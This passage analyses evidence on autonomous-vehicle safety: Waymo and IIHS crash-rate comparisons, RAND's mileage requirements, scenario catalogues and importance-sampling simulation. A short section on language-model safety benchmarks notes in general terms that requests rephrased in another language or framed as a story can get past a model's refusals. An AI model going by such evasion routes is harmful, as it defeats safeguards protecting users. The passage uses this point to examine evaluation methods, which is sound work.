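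Waymo then corrects the human crash rate for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Police records contain the other 68 percent, so dividing the recorded rate of about 2.56 per million miles by 0.68 gives a corrected rate of 3.77. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82. The 32 percent is a national estimate with no confidence interval, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary from place to place. But Waymo applies no correction to airbag deployments, and its reduction in those is also 82 percent.

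The last adjustment is for where the cars drive. Suppose human drivers in a county have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and divide their miles equally between the two, so the county average is 5. A taxi fleet that does 90 percent of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4. Waymo's researchers do this with small map cells, weighting the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's share of miles there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but the researchers cannot adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

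Fifteen researchers, including staff of Waymo and IIHS, wrote a checklist for such studies called Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE), which Waymo says is on its way to becoming an international standard. Its main recommendations include reconciling the different rules for reporting human and automated crashes, and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. If one system improves from 750,000 miles per crash to 1 million, and another from 250,000 to 500,000, both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first cuts its crash rate by 25 percent and the second by 50 percent.

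### The study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety

Teoh and colleagues made their own count from the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, so the 1,692 reports covered only 977 separate incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, that were not really crashes, or in which a person was driving, which left 736.

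The researchers removed Waymo's minor crashes instead of raising the human figures to include unreported ones. They read the company's description of every incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the cost of the sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes (22 percent) and counted both as reportable. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

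For comparison they used police-reported crashes on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas and years, and federal estimates of human mileage.

| Area | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
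| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The 95% interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 percent. For crashes with an injury, the reduction was 81 percent. The Austin figure tells us almost nothing, since human drivers would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance and Waymo had 2. (The preprint gives the difference as 3 percent and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4, depending on rounding.)

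Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the federal data, which appeared in 68 percent of the crashes they had called reportable, 42 percent of those they had called possibly reportable and 16 percent of the rest. They infer that they probably overcounted Waymo's crashes. The percentages don't support that inference, because the last group is much larger than the others. Applied to all 736 incidents, they give about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 the paper counted. Raising Waymo's count in proportion would lower the overall reduction in its crash rate from 68 percent to about 64, so the conclusion that Waymo crashes less often than human drivers still holds.

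### Why the San Francisco figures differ

Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, its best result on that measure among the five cities, while IIHS reports 35 percent fewer crashes there. Part of the difference is that the IIHS figure covers all reportable crashes, including those that only damaged property. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS study, by Teoh and colleagues, found 0.31 per million miles against 1.27 for human drivers, or 76 percent fewer.

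The rest comes mainly from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 for Waymo and 1.27 for IIHS. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the remaining factor of about 3.6 is probably mostly due to geography. During the study period Waymo's cars drove roughly within San Francisco County, and Waymo weights its benchmark toward the areas where they drove most. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, without this weighting. Teoh and colleagues defend it as reasonable and simple to define, but dense city streets have more crashes per mile, so the IIHS benchmark probably understates Waymo's improvement over human drivers.

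Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower than that of human drivers whichever benchmark is used, but the size of the gap varies. Comparing Waymo's current rate (0.67 per million miles) with the uncorrected IIHS benchmark (1.27) would still put Waymo 47 percent below human drivers. This comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that people often leave unreported.

The evidence on all reportable crashes in San Francisco is weaker. At the human crash rate for the whole period, Waymo's 16 million miles would have produced about 38 crashes. Weighting each year's human rate by Waymo's miles in that year lowers this to about 34. Waymo had 25, with a 95% interval from about 16 to 37, so the difference is barely significant against 38 and not significant against 34. Federal estimates of human mileage in the area also jumped in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be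 a data error.

### Why fewer miles were enough

RAND's table lists 161 million miles as the distance needed to show that a fleet causes fewer injuries than human drivers, but Waymo's researchers had a clear result after 7 million. RAND's figure is for a car that is 20 percent safer, and the number of miles needed falls quickly as the improvement grows. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* made this point in 2020, when almost all the miles the company had to analyze were test miles with trained operators.

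RAND's formula requires about 2 million miles for a car that is 82 percent safer, using the same benchmark of 77 injuries per 100 million miles, 95 percent confidence and 80 percent power. But the formula relies on an approximation that fails here, because we would expect only 0.3 injuries from the safer car over that distance. The exact Poisson probabilities give a better answer.

Suppose the fleet passes if it causes at most two injuries. If it is as dangerous as human drivers and drives far enough for them to average 6.3 injuries, its chance of passing is

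$$e^{-6.3}\left(1 + 6.3 + \frac{6.3^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.05,$$

which is the 5 percent that 95% confidence allows. At 0.77 injuries per million miles, human drivers take about 8.2 million miles to average 6.3. A fleet that is 82 percent safer would average 1.1 injuries over that distance and pass 89 percent of the time. (Allowing only one injury would shorten the test to about 6 million miles, but the power would be 79 percent, just short of the target.)

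So the test would need about 8 million miles, a twentieth of RAND's figure. It would need only about 1.7 million if it used Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles.

The short test works only for a car that is much safer than human drivers. A car that is 20 percent safer would pass it only 12 percent of the time, and nobody in 2016 could know which kind of car a developer had. Kalra and Paddock chose a modest improvement for their main table, though their formulas also allow for large ones. Waymo's record adds evidence that the improvement can be large.

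### Deaths

Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to test whether its cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers in the same areas, although its 271.3 million miles almost equal the 275 million that RAND calculated for deaths.

But the 275 million miles must be free of deaths, and Waymo's are not. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a news report from Tucson, Arizona, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The Waymo may have done nothing wrong, but the comparison counts deaths regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers. With one death, RAND's method requires about 435 million miles. That would show only that the cars are no deadlier than human drivers, and the test might not have enough statistical power to detect an improvement.

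The number of miles needed also depends on the benchmark. RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a national average that includes freeways. The human data in the IIHS study contain 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of city driving, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six involvements over the distance Waymo has driven. If Waymo's cars are 82 percent safer on fatal crashes too, a test with 80 percent power needs about 286 million miles, which Waymo may well have passed by the end of September 2026. With RAND's benchmark, the same test needs about 580 million. If the cars are only 50 percent safer on fatal crashes, the test needs more than 500 million miles even with the higher city benchmark.

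The fall in serious-injury crashes is some evidence about deaths, since the same kinds of collision cause both. Waymo also argues that its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distracted driving, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. But neither this argument nor the injury data measures the death rate.

### Objections to the evidence

The most common complaint is that the data come from Waymo. Its staff wrote both peer-reviewed papers, and IIHS had to use its mileage figures. Companies also write the crash reports, and Teoh and colleagues cite a federal settlement with Cruise over its failure to fully report the pedestrian crash.

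Waymo answers that reporting is a legal duty, that NHTSA can investigate inconsistencies, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. The size of the gap is a better answer, because Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage more than fivefold or leave out about 840 injury crashes to hide a rate as high as that of human drivers. Insurance claims are a partial check, since other people file them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either.

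A subtler version of this objection concerns the wording of the reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified only 7 of them from the text. IIHS also used the descriptions to decide who struck whom, which casts doubt on its finding that Waymo's cars rear-end others 91 percent less often. Jang therefore repeated the analysis with the recorded points of contact. In serious rear-end crashes, the automated cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, whereas human drivers do both equally often. The companies fill in those fields too, but a point of contact leaves less room for interpretation than a written description.

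Empty cars also complicate the comparison of injury rates, because a human-driven car always has someone in it to injure, while 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count were empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports from state data that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Jang looked at crashes above a severity threshold and found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of those involving driverless cars and 66 percent of those involving human drivers. The share was 44 percent for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars account for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that its reduction in airbag deployments is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. This is convincing evidence that its cars have fewer violent crashes, but empty cars still explain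 part of the reduction in injuries.

Infobae reports in *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) that Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks dashboards of averages can work as public relations that play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. Waymo's figures do leave out a stopped car that blocks a street without causing a crash. That omission matters to a city deciding whether to admit the cars, but it does not undermine a claim about injuries. Other critics quoted in the article object to comparing the cars with the average human driver, who may be distracted or in an old car.

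Other companies' cars are harder to assess, because no national rule requires operators to report mileage and only Waymo publishes enough of it. IIHS could count 41 reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars but could not calculate a rate. Waymo's record can't be assumed to apply to other companies. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) used mileage that companies had given to California regulators. They found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. These were early figures, from about a million miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise.

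Jang avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. Across all companies, single-vehicle crashes and collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. But these shares cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require companies to report mileage by month, location and mode of operation. They also warn that reading every crash description by hand will not be feasible as fleets grow.

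The hardest objection is that none of this evidence existed when Waymo first carried passengers without a driver. Waymo justifies the first release with its safety case, and also cites a later RAND study which found that releasing cars only slightly better than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That argument holds only if the cars are already better than human drivers, which is what a regulator needs to establish before the first release.

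Waymo's record does help in judging later releases. Its injury-crash rate has been below the local human rate in all five cities where it reports results. By the rule that Littlewood and Strigini give for a record of successes, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of the same result in a similar sixth city at 6 in 7. For a company with no earlier cities, the same rule gives 1 in 2. But Waymo pools the miles of many software versions, so the record describes the fleet's history more directly than the version on the road today.

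## Testing situations instead of miles

Before anyone rides in the car, a developer wants to gather evidence, within weeks, about the version it plans to release. Scenario-based testing is meant to provide this by putting the car through a chosen set of traffic situations instead of accumulating miles.

The argument for testing situations is that very little happens in an ordinary mile. At the American rate Kalra and Paddock used, 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, drivers cover about 526,000 miles between crashes. A test car would need 2.4 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles per hour to cover that distance, and it would spend nearly all of that time on driving that any serious candidate can handle. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, call validation by distance economically unacceptable for highly automated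 cars and propose deliberately varying the situations instead. In simulation, testers can stage thousands of near-collisions without endangering anyone, then repeat them with the next software version.

### From a sentence to a test

Menzel and colleagues define three levels of detail for test scenarios. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car into the path of the automated car". Experts can argue about it and suggest variations.

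A logical scenario replaces the words with physical quantities, each with a range. For the pedestrian, these might be the car's speed (3 to 13 meters per second), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 3 meters per second), the distance between them when the pedestrian steps out (1 to 40 meters) and the height of the parked car. The scenario can also include conditions that link the quantities, for example that the parked car must hide the pedestrian. Menzel and colleagues make it optional to include how often each value occurs on real roads.

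A concrete scenario has a single value for each quantity. For example, a car is moving at 5 meters per second when a pedestrian steps out 4 meters ahead at 1.5 meters per second. Only a concrete scenario can be run. It becomes a test when the tester adds the expected behavior, in this case that the car does not hit the pedestrian.

The chosen values determine how hard the test is. Ignoring reaction time, a car at speed $v$ that has to stop within a distance $d$ must brake at $v^2/2d$, which is about 3.1 m/s² in this example. At 40 meters it would need only 0.3 m/s², and any car would pass. At 1 meter it would need 12.5 m/s², well over the 7 m/s² or so that tires can provide on a dry road, so no car could pass.

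The number of possible tests grows quickly as quantities are added. Four quantities with ten values each give 10,000 concrete scenarios, and eight give 100 million. Engineers call this the parameter explosion and deal with it by picking representative values. Menzel and colleagues concede that the selection methods they discuss do not establish how much coverage is enough.

The three levels come from work around PEGASUS, a German project on automated highway driving. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning* (2018) describes it as a joint effort by carmakers, suppliers, toolmakers, certifiers and research institutes to agree on standard test methods and build a shared scenario database. An international standard for scenario testing, ISO 34502, and United Nations guidelines later adopted the same levels.

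### Where the scenarios come from

*A Needle in a Haystack* (2021) distinguishes scenarios that experts write from those that engineers extract from data. Waymo uses both kinds. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the company starts with combinations of road users, road features and maneuvers, and removes any that cannot lead to a conflict. It then compares the list with crash records to make sure it includes every known type of crash. Police records contain little information about how people moved before a crash, so Waymo also uses video from studies of everyday driving, dashboard cameras and its own cars.

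When Waymo expanded from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to San Francisco and downtown Phoenix, its engineers kept the scenarios that still applied and looked for what was new. Their cars had recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. The engineers therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

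### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

These tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising and the Waymo has to brake or swerve. Waymo compares its software with a computer model of a sober driver who is watching the road. Its engineers group the scenarios by type of conflict, and in each group the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model. They limit the number of scenarios that the model always passes or always fails, because these cannot separate good driving from bad.

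The set for San Francisco and Phoenix had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, and 48 percent of the scenarios involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the standard, but they don't report how many collisions it or the model had. Waymo did all the scoring in simulation, mostly with sensor data it had recorded on a test track. As a check, the engineers ran about 70 of the scenarios on a track with soft mannequins and required the simulation to show at least as many collisions as the track did.

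The collision count excludes cases in which another vehicle hits the Waymo from behind, because the model would have had the same result. The tests also ignore what happens after the Waymo takes evasive action, such as a following car hitting it when it brakes hard. Yet rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes on real roads. The tests are therefore good evidence of how the software reacts to other people's mistakes, but they provide little evidence about the most common type of Waymo injury crash.

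### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Waymo has also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started from all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. It kept the 72 that suited the software, based on criteria such as Waymo having a map of the place and the speed limit being at most 45 miles per hour. An outside engineering firm, which did not know what the work was for, reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other records. Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its software.

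| Role of the replaced driver | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | Outcome unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the surprising move that led to the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond to it | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Scanlon and colleagues made the test harder by assuming that the other road user would take no evasive action.

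Much of the perfect score in the first row follows from the software's design, because a car that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights cannot repeat a crash caused by speeding or running a red light. The second row is a better test of skill, though Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) pointed out that the study was not independent.

The bigger problem is that the tests use records of human crashes, which contain the situations that people handled badly. Those records will miss situations that people handle easily but software might handle badly. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated fleet may have different crashes, and they warn against treating the results as a full estimate of the safety benefit.

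### An independent test: the Behavioral Safety Assessment

Researchers at the University of Michigan have designed a test that an outside body could run without knowing how the car works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driving-license exam, and a Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic. *Part II*, published in October 2026, reports the results. The researchers mainly tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving program that many researchers use and that may be well behind commercial systems.

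The competency test covers 14 skills, such as following another car, turning left across traffic and reacting to a pedestrian. For most skills, the researchers vary two quantities and grade each combination by how hard the car must brake or accelerate to avoid a collision. They set the grades using records of human driving. For a pedestrian who suddenly crosses the road, braking of 0.33 to 1.96 m/s² is low risk, up to 3.78 is medium and up to 7.06 is high. The 4-meter example above would be medium. They leave out trivial and impossible cases and test the high-risk combinations most densely.

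This produced 783 cases, and the researchers ran each one three times. A collision in any run meant the car failed that skill. Autoware passed six skills and failed eight.

| Failed skill | Cases | Runs that ended in a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 51 | 71% |
| Another vehicle turns left across the car's path | 99 | 56% |
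| Another vehicle merges into a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Car turns right | 37 | 32% |
| Car merges into a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Another vehicle turns right into the car's path | 72 | 3% |
| Car turns left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

Autoware hit no pedestrians in 150 runs at a crosswalk, but it hit them in 79 percent of runs where there was no crosswalk. It would have had a perfect score for avoiding pedestrians on a test set that included only crosswalks.

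The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 with the Full Self-Driving feature on a real track, where robotic platforms carried a dummy car and a dummy child. It passed all ten cases, five for each of two skills. Ten passes are weak evidence, since a car that failed a quarter of such tests would still have a 6 percent chance of passing all ten. Liu and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, not as a judgment of Tesla.

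For the Driving Intelligence Test, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps in a simulated copy of the university's test track. The simulation made dangerous behavior by other drivers more common, then corrected for this when calculating the crash rate. The result was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, who have about three per million miles. Autoware received the true positions of surrounding objects instead of working them out from sensor data, so the result leaves out perception errors.

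The laps also exposed faults the researchers had not been looking for. For example, Autoware got stuck in a small roundabout when another vehicle edged in at a particular position. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

### What a passed catalogue proves

The two tests give different kinds of answer. Six skills out of 14 is not a crash rate, and no arithmetic on the competency results alone could turn it into one. Suppose a car meets scenario $i$ on average $f_i$ times per mile and crashes in a fraction $p_i$ of those encounters. Its crash rate per mile is then

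$$r = \sum_i f_i\,p_i + r_0,$$

where $r_0$ is the rate of crashes in situations that are not in the catalogue. Scenario tests measure $p_i$. To get from there to $r$, a tester also needs the frequencies $f_i$, and either a complete catalogue or a limit on $r_0$.

The crash rate depends heavily on how often each situation occurs. If a car hits the pedestrian in 1 percent of encounters, and an encounter happens once in 100,000 miles, these encounters add 0.1 crashes per million miles. If one happens every 10,000 miles, they add 1 crash per million miles, which is more than Waymo's entire rate of injury crashes. The tester also has to measure $p_i$ on the mix of easy and hard cases that occurs on real roads. Autoware's 79 percent comes from a mix that leaves out trivial cases and favors hard ones, so it overstates how often the software would hit such pedestrians in real traffic.

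Comparing a car with a human driver does not require knowing how common each scenario is, provided the catalogue is complete and the car gets into each situation no more often than the human does. Under those conditions, a car that does at least as well as the human in every scenario will have at least as low a failure rate.

But Waymo compares its software with the driver model by group, and Kusano and colleagues say beating the model in every variation is impractical. Suppose a group contains 100 tests of a common variation and 100 of a rare one. The car collides 10 times in the common variation and never in the rare one, while the model collides 20 times, all in the rare one. The car passes because it has fewer collisions in total. But if the common variation makes up 90 percent of real encounters, the car will crash in 9 percent of them and the model in only 2 percent. Kusano and colleagues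 attach no real-world frequencies to their scenarios and say they are not trying to estimate a crash rate.

Completeness is the harder condition to meet, and Waymo has published a rare measurement of how incomplete a catalogue can be. Before the launch in San Francisco and Phoenix, its engineers reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided after another road user did something surprising. The catalogue did not cover 106 of them, or 25 percent (95% interval, about 21 to 30 percent).

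Waymo's response is to keep collecting scenarios, and its engineers added ones for the missing events. Vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unfamiliar ways accounted for 46 of the 106 missing events. Without those 46, the missing share would have been about 14 percent. The best evidence that the catalogue is becoming more complete would be a smaller missing share in each new batch of events, but Kusano and colleagues report only one batch. Even a falling share would be weak evidence that the catalogue covers situations so rare that test drivers have not met them yet.

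Another reply is to measure coverage directly. The types of collision in the Michigan competency test account for only 63.3 percent of reported crashes in the surrounding county. Within each skill, Liu and colleagues aim for 95 percent confidence that the car can avoid a collision. Unlike the confidence in a statistical bound, this confidence rests on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The roundabout fault is a reason to doubt this assumption, since it appeared only when the other vehicle was in one particular position.

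For these reasons, both teams use scenario tests alongside other methods. Waymo also replays large amounts of recorded driving with new software, and Liu and colleagues use the Driving Intelligence Test to estimate the rate. A scenario catalogue is most useful for finding faults and checking that a new version can still handle what the old one could. Failing is also more informative than passing, because one collision in an easy and common situation is enough to show a car is not ready.

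### Hazardous prompts as scenarios

The counterpart for language models is a benchmark with a fixed list of hazardous prompts, such as requests for weapon instructions, and a rule for judging the replies. The share of harmful replies corresponds to $p_i$, so it is not the rate in ordinary use, and neither are the error rates in OpenAI's Production Benchmarks.

The frequencies are probably easier to find for language models than for cars. A company with a popular chatbot can sample its own conversations and estimate how often users make each common kind of request.

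The assumption that a catalogue of test situations is complete is much weaker for AI models that answer written requests. Physics and road layout limit what can happen in front of a car, and decades of crash records show what usually does. A written request can take almost any form, and some users deliberately look for wording that the developer did not anticipate, whereas drivers and pedestrians seldom search for gaps in Waymo's catalogue. Passing one case is also weaker evidence that a model will pass similar ones. A car that stops for a pedestrian 4 meters away will usually stop for one at 4.1 meters, but a model that refuses a request may comply when the same request arrives in another language or as part of a story.

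## Simulating rare crashes to shorten the test

Testers cannot calculate a crash rate from a catalogue of scenarios unless they also know how often each one occurs. A traffic simulator can supply those frequencies by surrounding the automated car with virtual drivers modeled on recorded traffic. If the virtual drivers are realistic, dangerous situations arise about as often as they do on real roads.

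Simulation could also cover the miles that would take too long to drive on real roads. RAND's 100 real cars would need 500 years to cover 11 billion miles, while 10,000 simulated cars running at ten times real time would need about six months.

But a developer who releases software every few weeks cannot spend six months testing each version. Crashes are also as rare in simulated miles as in real ones, so those 11 billion miles would contain only about 100 deaths. Liu and colleagues call testing by mileage alone impractical even in simulation.

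### Importance sampling

The usual way to shorten the test is to simulate dangerous events more often than they occur in ordinary traffic, then correct the results for this. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) was an early proposal to test cars this way. It argues that nobody can verify that a car always drives "correctly", because a car might have to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck. It proposes instead to estimate the probability of a dangerous outcome in ordinary traffic.

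Let $x$ stand for everything that happens on a simulated trip, let $p(x)$ be its probability in ordinary traffic, and let $c(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. The crash rate per trip is the sum of $p(x)\,c(x)$ over all possible trips. Now suppose the tester draws trips from a different distribution $q$, which is rich in dangerous events. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the sum unchanged:

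$$r = \sum_x p(x)\,c(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,c(x).$$

So the tester can run $n$ trips drawn from $q$ and estimate the rate as

$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Importance sampling weights each simulated crash by $p/q$, its probability in real driving divided by its probability in the test, so a crash that the test made a thousand times more common counts as a thousandth of a crash.

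Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car crashes in 10 percent of these cut-ins and at no other time. The true rate is 1 crash in 100,000 trips. Estimating it to within 20 percent takes 96 crashes, and so 9.6 million ordinary trips. If the tester makes cut-ins happen on half of all trips, each cut-in has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 trips there will be about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes, and the estimate is

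$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{2{,}000} = 0.00001,$$

or 1 in 100,000, again to within about 20 percent. The test is 4,800 times shorter.

### How a bad choice of q gives a wrong answer

Suppose there is also a danger that the tester did not think of. On 1 trip in 20,000, a truck ahead drops its load, and the car crashes in 80 percent of these cases. (For simplicity, no trip has both a cut-in and a fallen load.) Fallen loads add 4 crashes per 100,000 trips, so the true rate is 5 per 100,000 trips.

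If the tester's simulation contains no fallen loads, 2,000 trips will still give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, with an interval of about 20 percent either way. That estimate is a fifth of the true rate, and running more trips only narrows the interval around the wrong number. This test violates the condition that Feng, Sun and colleagues state in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023): $q$ must give some probability to every trip that could happen in ordinary traffic and end in a crash.

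Meeting the condition does not guarantee a reliable estimate. Suppose the tester includes fallen loads at their natural frequency, which gives them a weight of 1. A test of 2,000 trips then has a 92 percent chance of containing no crash from a fallen load, in which case the estimated rate will be about 1 in 100,000, as before. In the other 8 percent of tests, at least one such crash occurs, and the estimate is at least ten times too high. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many tests would be exactly right, but a developer who runs one test will almost certainly get a wrong answer.

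A common precaution is to draw some of the trips from ordinary traffic. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends this because the model that picks out the dangerous cases may be wrong. If half of the trips are ordinary, $q$ is at least half of $p$, so no crash can have a weight above 2. This limits how much one unexpected crash can distort the estimate, but it does not make unforeseen dangers appear any sooner.

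So the tester needs a good way to identify dangerous moments. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, say existing methods tend either to flag too many moments or to miss real dangers. Flagging too many makes the test longer, but missing a danger is worse because it produces the fallen-load problem.

### The curse of rarity

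Real traffic is much harder to handle than the cut-in example, because a trip consists of many small decisions by many drivers. A trip's weight is the product of the ratios $p/q$ at every step. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the weight is about 14,000, and if it is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003. A few trips with very large weights then dominate the estimate, so most importance-sampling tests of automated cars covered only short scenes with a few other vehicles.

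Deep learning can handle many variables, but it needs informative data. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that it fails here because critical events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them. Suppose only one moment in a million tells a neural network anything about crashes, and the rest add random noise that averages out to zero. Including those other moments leaves the average unchanged but makes its variance at least a million times larger, so the noise hides the useful signal.

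The factor of a million depends on the noise being about as large in ordinary moments as in critical ones. Liu and Feng think this assumption is reasonable early in training, when the network's settings are still random. They also point out that the critical data must include near misses as well as crashes, since a network needs both to learn what separates them.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

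Feng, Liu and colleagues used this idea to create dangerous traffic for testing cars. They began with ordinary traffic modeled on recordings of real drivers in Michigan. Every tenth of a second, each virtual vehicle either changes lanes or picks one of 31 levels of braking or acceleration, with probabilities taken from the recordings.

The simulation then checks whether any nearby vehicle could soon cause a crash with the automated car, and by what move. Usually none could, and traffic continues as normal. When one could, a neural network sets the probability that it makes the dangerous move, anywhere from 0.1 to 99.9 percent. All the other vehicles keep behaving naturally, so their ratios stay at 1 and the weights remain manageable.

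The network learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Each crash lowers its score by an amount that grows with the crash's weights, so training favors traffic in which the most likely real crashes are common and have small weights. Maximizing the score is equivalent to making the final estimate as precise as possible. Feng and colleagues called their version "dense" because it trains only on critical moments. In a simpler experiment, where the network only had to cause as many crashes as possible, they discarded 99.3 percent of the data. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while a standard version trained on all the data made no progress.

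The scoring rule also unintentionally rewards a network for avoiding the crashes that have large weights. When Feng and colleagues trained the network on traffic it controlled, the simulated crash rate rose, which looked like success, but the resulting test underestimated the car's true crash rate. They fixed this by collecting the training data from traffic in which the chance of the dangerous move stayed at 1 percent, regardless of what the network learned.

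The following table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
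| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the two-lane highway test, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times more common but made the test only 2,100 times shorter. Reaching the same precision takes about 290 crashes in the trained traffic, compared with about 30 in ordinary traffic, because the trained traffic's crashes have unequal weights and a few with large weights add most of the uncertainty.

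### What the check covered

Feng and colleagues checked the highway result by also simulating 234 million drives in ordinary traffic. The weighted results from 3.15 million drives in trained traffic agreed with the ordinary-traffic results on overall crash rate, crash types, impact speeds and near misses.

This is good evidence that the reweighting works, but it is not precise. At the reported rate, the 234 million ordinary drives contained only about 37 crashes, which fixes the benchmark to within about a third. A bias of 20 percent could have gone unnoticed, and the comparisons of individual crash types rest on even fewer events. The check also compares one simulation with another, so it doesn't show whether ordinary simulated traffic gives the same crash rate as a real road. Michigan Engineering (2023), the university's news service, said that the method makes testing "much cheaper", which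 is a fair description for simulation.

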